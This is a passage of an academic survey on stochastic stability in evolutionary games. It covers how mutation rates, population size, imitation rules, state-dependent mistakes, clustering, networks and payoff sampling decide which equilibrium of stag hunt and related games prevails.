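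Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2012), in *How small are small mutation rates?*, work out when the approximation is good. In each step of their process, one random individual switches strategy with probability ε. Otherwise it compares its average payoff with that of another random individual, and the higher the other's payoff, the more likely it is to copy that individual. They measure the error by the total variation distance, the largest amount by which the approximation misstates the share of time spent in any set of states.

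Except in games where the best reply to each strategy is the other one, it is enough for ε to be below a quantity of order 1/(n ln n). A mutant that takes over needs about n ln n steps to do so, and the bound keeps the next mutant from arriving in the meantime. Without any selection, the bound on the error has an explicit form,

8n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))ε.

For 30 players this is about 950ε, so a mutation rate of 10⁻⁵ guarantees an error below 1 per cent.

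Mutations must be far rarer in games where both strategies can coexist, with a rate below order e^(−n)/√n in units where the strength of selection is 1. For 100 players, this is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, whereas 1/(n ln n) is 0.002. Selection keeps restoring the mixture in these games, so the population takes exponentially long to become uniform. Unless mutations are extremely rare, new mutants nearly always arrive first.

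The mild bound does not apply to the stag hunters in earlier sections, even though a stag hunt is not a coexistence game. For 30 players, 1/(n ln n) is about 0.01, yet when hunters revise one at a time, the stochastically stable state prevails only at mutation rates below 3 × 10⁻⁶. The thresholds differ because of the copying rule. In the process of Wu and colleagues, an individual sometimes copies someone who earns less, so a single mutant always has some chance of taking over. Hunters who copy only the better strategy never copy a lone stag hunter, so the population can leave all-hare only if several mistakes coincide.

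*Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* (Traulsen, Pacheco and Imhof, 2006) shows that the outcome also depends on the population size n multiplied by the strength of selection w. Here w measures how strongly payoffs affect reproduction. If nw is much smaller than 1, chance dominates, and selection favors the replacement of B by A in a coordination game whenever x* is below one third. If nw is much larger than 1, selection never favors the replacement, as in the classical theory of evolutionary stability. Two seemingly contradictory definitions of stability thus describe the same process in different limits.

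### Where the order makes no difference

The limits in ε and n do commute in a large class of models without luck in matching. Sandholm's 2010 paper studies players who revise one at a time, know the expected payoffs and choose the best reply except for occasional errors. Some rules make all errors equally likely, and others, such as the logit rule, make errors rarer when they lose more payoff. For each rule, Sandholm computes how fast the long-run weight of every state shrinks as errors become rare and the population grows. This rate is the same whichever limit is taken first, and also when both are taken together.

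With equally likely errors, the weight of all-A relative to all-B is again roughly ε^((2x* − 1)n). For the stag hunt this is ε^(n/3), which is small whenever ε is small or n is large. Lowering ε and raising n both favor hare, so the order of the limits does not matter. Under random matching the order does matter, because rarer mistakes favor stag while larger populations that revise one at a time favor hare.

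In *Large deviations and stochastic stability in the small noise double limit*, Sandholm and Staudigl (2016) extend the analysis to general noisy best-reply rules when the noise vanishes before the population grows. They find the most likely path between two equilibria by solving an optimal control problem instead of counting mistakes.

Under imitation, the order of limits matters again, even with expected payoffs. The standard example is the Hawk–Dove game, in which animals contest a territory and aggression is the better strategy only while it is rare. In Sandholm's *Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents* (2012), the population spends nearly all its time near the mixture of hawks and doves if n goes to infinity first. If ε goes to zero first, it spends nearly all its time in a state of all hawks or all doves, although neither state is an equilibrium.

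The appropriate order depends on the application. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson, whose work Sandholm builds on, argue that people experiment and make mistakes too often for the small-ε limit to suit most economic settings, so the large-population limit is usually more appropriate. Genetic mutations may be rare enough to justify taking the small-ε limit first.

Sandholm also considers populations in which each strategy has at least one committed player, who uses it whatever it earns. Imitators then always have an example of each strategy to copy, so no strategy can disappear. In two-strategy games, both orders of limits then give the same long-run prediction, which holds even without mutations. It matches the large-population prediction, so hawks and doves coexist, even if a very large population has only one committed hawk and one committed dove.

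## Other imitation rules, mutation patterns and ways of meeting

In most of the models so far, players copy whichever strategy has earned more, all mistakes are equally likely, and all groupings of players are equally likely. Changing one of these assumptions at a time overturns some conclusions but not others. A test case is the hunt in which a stag is worth 21, a hare is worth 2, and catching the stag takes all three hunters. The payoff from hunting stag (A) minus the payoff from hunting hare (B) is −2, −2 and 5 with zero, one and two A co-players. All-hare is stochastically stable in this game when everyone meets everyone, even though all-stag gives each player 7.

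### When success only improves the odds of being copied

In the Moran process, a standard model from population genetics, one individual reproduces in each step, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen individual. The chance of reproducing is proportional to fitness, which is commonly set at 1 − w plus w times the average payoff, where w is the strength of selection. For example, if 30 hunters play in pairs with payoffs 3, 0, 2 and 2, and w is 0.1, a lone stag hunter earns nothing and has a fitness of 0.9, while each hare hunter has a fitness of 1.1. The stag hunter reproduces in 2.7 per cent of steps, compared with 3.3 per cent if payoffs did not matter, so stag hunting can still spread despite its lower payoff.

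Fudenberg and Imhof (2008), in *Monotone Imitation Dynamics in Large Populations*, list several imitation rules for people that work in the same way. In one, a player copies someone chosen at random if their payoff, after a random shock, falls short of an aspiration level. Another is a pairwise comparison like the one Wu and colleagues use.

Under these rules a single mutant can take over a population, so the approximation for rare mutations from the previous section applies. Fudenberg and Imhof proved this approximation in 2006 for any number of strategies. The probability of each jump between uniform states is proportional to the rate at which the new mutant appears times its chance of taking over. The two-strategy formula φ_A/(φ_A + φ_B) is a special case. The approximation is still commonly used, for example in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025).

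Counting mutations no longer singles out one strategy, because one mutation is enough to leave any uniform state. The share of time spent in each uniform state stays positive in the limit as ε goes to zero, so every strategy is stochastically stable by Foster and Young's definition. The prediction is the size of each share.

The luck of the matching also has much less effect when the probability of copying is linear in payoffs. Suppose that one randomly chosen player at a time compares payoffs with another and copies with probability 1/2 plus one eighth of the difference. The average of this probability over all possible matchings equals its value at the average payoffs, so the 30 hunters who play in pairs behave the same way whether they meet one random partner or everyone. With rare mutations, they hunt stag about 0.02 per cent of the time. If they instead all copied the better strategy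 after one random match, they would nearly always hunt stag. The efficient result of Robson and Vega-Redondo therefore depends on players reacting fully to any lead, however small or lucky.

Most smooth rules are not exactly linear, so some effect of luck remains. Ellison and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5 that this effect fades continuously as the number of rounds R grows, provided that switching probabilities depend continuously on payoffs and that the chain between uniform states can get from any state to any other. Taking ε to zero before or after R goes to infinity then gives the same result. The rule of copying the higher earner fails both conditions. It fails the second because a lone stag hunter never takes over. Smoothing also removes the discontinuity in their three-player example with an exact tie. If players switch only when the payoff difference exceeds a normally distributed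 random threshold, many rounds give nearly the same behavior as infinitely many, however small the variance of the threshold.

Smooth rules can still lead to different long-run outcomes. Consider a pairwise game in which A earns 5 against A and 1 against B, while B always earns 2.9. Strategy A is both efficient and risk-dominant. If fitness equals payoff (w = 1), a population of 100 with rare mutations spends about 400 times as long at all-B as at all-A. A is then at a large proportional disadvantage when rare, with a fitness close to 1 against B's 2.9. If fitness is instead e raised to the payoff, the population spends about 2,700 times as long at all-A as at all-B. The two versions agree when selection is weak, because fitness is then nearly linear in payoffs under both. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* finds more generally that results for weak selection need not hold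 under stronger selection if the population is finite.

### Averaging evenly over the groups

In 2009, Shun Kurokawa and Yasuo Ihara found a criterion for games in groups of g players, and *Evolutionary games in the multiverse* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2010) derives it for any two-strategy game. In a large population under weak selection, an A-mutant is more likely to take over a B population than a B-mutant is to take over an A population if the sum of A's payoff advantages over B is positive. The sum gives equal weight to each possible number of A co-players, from 0 to g − 1.

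The reason is easiest to see with exponential fitness, the version of the Moran process that Gokhale and Traulsen use. A takeover passes through every number of A-players from 1 to n − 1, and the ratio of the two takeover probabilities is the product of the fitness ratios along the way. With exponential fitness, that product depends only on the sum of A's average leads at all these sizes. When A is rare, its players mostly have no A co-players, and when it is common, most of their co-players play A. Over the whole range, each number of A co-players comes up equally often. The exact result is

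φ_A / φ_B = exp(w [ (n/g) · S − D ]),

where S is the sum of the leads and D is the payoff at all-A minus the payoff at all-B. The correction D is there because a takeover leaves out the two uniform states themselves.

In the test hunt, S = −2 − 2 + 5 = 1 and D = 5, so the exponent is w(n/3 − 5). Selection favors stag when there are more than 15 hunters. With 30 hunters, the population hunts stag 62 per cent of the time at w = 0.1 and 99 per cent at w = 1. With 12 hunters, hare has a slight advantage.

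The result differs from the one under average payoffs because the Moran process depends on the size of the leads. In the average-payoff model, players respond only to which strategy is ahead, and hare is ahead over slightly more than half the range. But hare is never ahead by more than 2, while stag is ahead by up to 5. The even average gives the same result here as random matching in triples, where the result depends instead on the payoff of 7 that three stag hunters earn when they meet. The even average also coincides with the criterion that van Damme and Carlsson derived from small errors about payoffs.

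A strategy can be more likely to take over than its rival and still be less likely to do so than a neutral mutant, whose chance is 1/n. Gokhale and Traulsen find that for a lone A-mutant to do better than a neutral one, the sum of the leads, weighted by g, g − 1, …, 1, must be positive. Groups with few A-players get the largest weights because a mutant must first survive while rare. In the test hunt the sum is 3(−2) + 2(−2) + 5 = −5, so a lone stag hunter does worse than a neutral mutant. A lone hare hunter among stag hunters does worse still, with a sum of 3(−5) + 2(2) + 2 = −9. For pairs, the condition reduces to x* being below one third. In larger groups it has no such direct link to the mixed equilibrium.

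### Mistakes that depend on the situation

So far the mistake rate ε has been the same in every state. James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed in 1996 that if mistake rates can vary arbitrarily with the state of the population, a suitable choice of them can make any equilibrium stochastically stable.

When 30 hunters all meet one another in the pairwise hunt, it takes 21 mistakes to establish stag and 10 to end it. If players make mistakes with probability ε while hare is ahead but ε³ while stag is ahead, establishing stag still has a probability of order ε²¹, but ending it has one of order ε³⁰, so all-stag is the only stochastically stable state. Mistake rates can also reverse the outcome under random matching, where it takes 2 mistakes to establish stag and 8 to end it. All-hare becomes stochastically stable instead if mistakes have probability ε⁵ at all-hare and ε at all-stag.

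These examples need mistake rates that shrink at different speeds. If stag hunters are only ten times less likely to make a mistake, the powers of ε stay the same and so does the stochastically stable state. At ε = 0.01, the ratio of time the average-payoff population spends at all-stag to time at all-hare would rise from about 5 × 10⁻²³ to about 5 × 10⁻¹³.

The usual reply is that a model of mistakes needs a justification, and that plausible justifications rule out most patterns of mistakes. Blume (1994), in *How Noise Matters*, requires that the odds of choosing the better strategy depend only on how much better it is, not on which strategy it is. This allows both equally likely mistakes and the logit rule, in which mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. For pairwise coordination games with average payoffs and one player revising at a time, Blume proves that every such rule selects the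 risk-dominant strategy in large populations. Any rule that violates this requirement selects the other strategy in some coordination game.

In a model by Eric van Damme and Jörgen Weibull, players can make mistakes less often by giving up some payoff. They therefore take more care when more is at stake, and the risk-dominant equilibrium again prevails in pairwise coordination games. In the pairwise hunt, a mistake lowers a player's payoff by 2 at all-hare and by 1 at all-stag, so players are more careful at all-hare, which makes it even harder to leave.

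The agreement Blume found among symmetric rules does not extend to larger groups, where payoffs are no longer linear in the share of A-players. Blume gives an example in which A's lead at a share p is −c + (a + c)p². This describes a three-player hunt that needs everyone, where A's lead is a if both other players choose A and −c otherwise. Equally likely mistakes select A if a > 3c, whereas the logit rule selects it if a > 2c. The test hunt has c = 2 and a = 5, so a lies between 2c = 4 and 3c = 6. Equally likely mistakes therefore lead to hare and the logit rule leads to stag, although players in both cases know the average payoffs and nearly always choose the better strategy.

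For payoff leads that curve upward in this way, Blume shows that all symmetric rules select A exactly when its threshold is at most one half and it has the larger lead at its own uniform state. If the leads curve downward, the second condition is enough. In triples, they curve downward when A's lead with one A co-player is above the average of its leads with none and with two. This can happen when two hunters out of three can catch the stag. Blume also lets each player use a different symmetric rule, and the mixture selects the same strategy wherever all the rules agree.

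Recent work drops the assumption that mutations are rare. *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026) studies players who compare their payoff with what they would have earned by switching, in games where this difference does not depend on the others' choices. If mutation is equally likely in both directions, it draws behavior toward an even split without changing which strategy is more common. For example, a player who would cooperate 90 per cent of the time without mutation does so 82 per cent of the time at a mutation rate of 10 per cent. *When groups attract* (2026) allows any mutation rate for populations on hypergraphs, networks whose links can join more than two individuals. Players imitate individuals or whole groups, and the imitation rules can evolve along with behavior. The results hold for weak selection, where each imitation rule contributes separately to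 the frequency of cooperation. When mutations are not rare, the population settles into a steady mixture instead of jumping between uniform states, so the question of which state is stochastically stable does not arise.

### When like meets like

Real hunters often choose their companions. Kamiński and colleagues remark that their results would not change qualitatively if players clustered, for instance if A-players were more likely to meet other A-players, as long as every matching remained possible. They point out that this depends on taking ε to zero with n fixed.

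At a realistic mistake rate, clustering can determine whether most players hunt stag. In the earlier example, 30 pairwise hunters with payoffs 3, 0, 2 and 2 revise one at a time. Suppose that in a randomly chosen half of the periods, stag hunters pair up with each other as far as their number allows, and in the other half everyone is paired at random, as before. All matchings are still possible, so it still takes three mistakes to establish the stag hunt and eight to end it, and all-stag is stochastically stable with or without clustering. But at ε = 0.01, a majority hunts stag only about 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the time without clustering, and more than 99.9999% of the time with it. Once there are four stag hunters, clustering gives stag at least an even chance of earning more than hare in each period, so the population can reach all-stag without a series of lucky matchings.

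The condition that every matching stays possible also matters. If the hunters sorted themselves by strategy in every period and all revised at once, ending the stag hunt would take 29 mistakes instead of 8, because stag hunters would always find each other unless only one were left. One random matching every billion periods would bring the number back to 8, though an observer could not notice the difference.

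In biology, clustering usually comes from relatedness, because offspring that settle near their parents meet relatives. Jeremy Van Cleve and Laurent Lehmann (2013) studied traits that vary continuously in such populations, measuring relatedness after allowing for competition among neighbors. Positive relatedness makes it easier for the efficient strategy to be stochastically stable, even if it isn't risk-dominant. Strong local competition can make relatedness negative, which makes outcomes that are neither efficient nor risk-dominant more likely. In large groups, this competition can turn a coordination game into a Hawk–Dove-type game, where a mixture of the two strategies is stochastically stable.

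Networks change the even-average criterion in a similar way. *Evolutionary multiplayer games on graphs with edge diversity* considers large random networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbors. Under weak selection, the criterion compares the payoffs of an A-player and a B-player who each have j co-players of their own kind. It weights the difference for each j by σ_j, which depends on the network and the rule for updating strategies, but not on the payoffs. In the test hunt, selection favors stag if 5σ₂ exceeds 2(σ₀ + σ₁), so a network that puts more weight on groups of one kind helps stag.

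Wang and Su (2026), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, derive conditions for cooperation in group games on arbitrary networks, again for weak selection. They find that group games can support cooperation on almost all networks. Star networks, in which one individual is linked to all the others, are particularly favorable to cooperation in group games, but cooperation fails on them when individuals interact in pairs. This is partly because group games bring together individuals who are two links apart.

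### Fixed neighbors

When players have fixed neighbors, their payoffs don't depend on random matching, but mistakes can spread from one place. In Miȩkisz's (2004) *Stochastic stability in spatial three-player games*, each player occupies a point of a triangular lattice and plays six three-player games, one in each small triangle that includes the point. Each player uses the same strategy in all six games, and one randomly chosen player at a time revises by the logit rule.

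In the coordination games, all-A is stochastically stable if a > b + c, and all-B is if a < b + c. This is again the even-average criterion, so all-stag is stochastically stable in the test hunt. The criterion applies because the lattice game has a potential. Switching the three members of a triangle from B to A one at a time changes the triangle's potential by −c, then −b, then a, for a total of a − b − c. In an exact tie, a very large population at a fixed low noise level mostly plays the strategy whose uniform state has the smaller payoff loss from deviating, as in the square-grid example.

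A mixture of strategies can also last on the lattice, which it cannot in random triples with rare mistakes. If a > 0 > c and b > 0, there is an equilibrium pattern in which every triangle contains one A-player and two B-players. If also b > a, this pattern and its two shifted copies are the stochastically stable states. The earlier game in which A earns 3, 1 and 5 and B earns 2, 6 and 4 has a = 1 and b = 5. In random triples with τ fixed, vanishing mistakes lead this game to all-A, whereas on the lattice one third of the players play A and two thirds play B. No player on the lattice can gain by changing, and chance in the matching cannot make the population uniform.

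The outcome changes again if the players stand on a circle and each plays only one game, with the two nearest neighbors. If mistakes are equally likely and a and c are both positive, the sign of b alone decides the outcome, because players at the border between an A-region and a B-region have one neighbor of each kind. In the test hunt b is 2, so hare wins. One hunter who switches to hare by mistake spoils the hunts of both neighbors, who then prefer hare too, and hare spreads around the circle without another mistake. Going back takes mistakes by about half the population, since a hunter switches to stag only if both neighbors hunt it.

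With the logit rule on the circle, the result depends on the number of players. Take a = 1, c = 3 and b = −0.1, where a population playing only B can earn 3, against 1 for only A. For the circle to leave all-B, one player must accept a loss of 3, after which A spreads by itself. For it to leave all-A, the first player to switch loses 1 and each later one loses 0.1, except the last. The two totals are equal at 22 players. Smaller circles settle at all-B and larger ones at all-A, even though everyone earns less at all-A. Under random matching, a larger population often helps the efficient strategy, but here it hurts B, because more players must switch to B at a loss.

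### Old information and direct experience

Players may also act on outdated payoffs. In the three-player model with time delays mentioned earlier, everyone meets everyone. In each period, the number of A-players moves one step in the direction that payoffs favored a fixed number of periods ago, unless a mistake moves it the other way.

In one example with 30 players, all-A and a mixture with 10 A-players are stable, and a mixture with 20 A-players is unstable. Without a delay, moving from the stable mixture to all-A takes as many mistakes as moving back. With a delay, the population keeps overshooting the stable mixture and circles around it, so at the top of a swing it needs fewer mistakes to cross the threshold to all-A. The delay does not make all-A easier to leave, because a population that plays only A does not swing. A delay of one period is therefore enough to favor all-A. If the unstable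 mixture instead has 22 A-players, leaving the stable mixture takes 12 mistakes without a delay and leaving all-A takes 8, and the delay must be at least five periods to reverse the outcome.

Players who don't know how well others have done may instead test the strategies themselves. Under best-experienced-payoff dynamics, a player revising their strategy tries each one k times, with new randomly drawn co-players each time, and adopts the one with the highest average payoff. *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich, 2021) analyzes this process in a very large population without mistakes. Random matching still affects choices in such a population, because each player relies on a small sample. Unlike imitators, these players can adopt a strategy that nobody else is using.

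Their main theorem for games with g players gives a condition for a uniform state to be locally stable, meaning that the population returns to it after a small disturbance. In a two-strategy game without ties, all-B is unstable if a single A-player among all the co-players in the tests can make A come out ahead, and stable otherwise. Near all-B, the tests include one A co-player far more often than two, so only single encounters matter.

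This condition depends strongly on group size. Suppose that group members each earn 3 if all choose A, 1 if all choose B, and nothing otherwise. In pairs, a player who tests each strategy twice and meets one A-player while testing A earns an average of 1.5 from A, which is more than the 1 from B, so all-B is unstable. In groups of three or more, a player testing A earns nothing if only one co-player chooses A, and both equilibria are stable for every k. When both are stable, the starting point determines which equilibrium prevails under payoff sampling, whereas the number of mistakes determines it under random matching with copying.

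We can work out the basins for the test hunt. If a share x of the population hunts stag, a test of stag succeeds with probability x², while a test of hare always gives a payoff of 2.

| Tests of each strategy (k) | Successful stag hunts needed | Stag spreads if its share is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Never |
| 2 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.73 |
| Unlimited | More than 2 in 7 | 0.53 |

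With one test, a player adopts stag with probability x², which is always less than x, so stag dies out from any mixed start. With three tests, a single success gives an average of 7/3, just above the value of a hare, and three attempts make a success fairly likely. With four tests, one success gives an average of only 1.75, below the value of a hare. The threshold therefore jumps back and forth as it approaches its average-payoff value with more tests.

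The only extensive evidence that Arigapudi and colleagues cite comes from games played in pairs. In the prisoner's dilemma, where defection always gives a higher payoff than cooperation, they find that defection is unstable for k = 2 or 3 if a cooperator who meets a defector does not lose too much. The population then settles at between 24 and 33 per cent cooperation. Across 29 laboratory sessions of one-shot games, subjects cooperated 37 per cent of the time on average. As in the model, they cooperated less when the loss from being exploited was larger, but the gain from exploiting others had no effect. Other theories can also explain the average rate, but they fit these effects of loss and gain less well.
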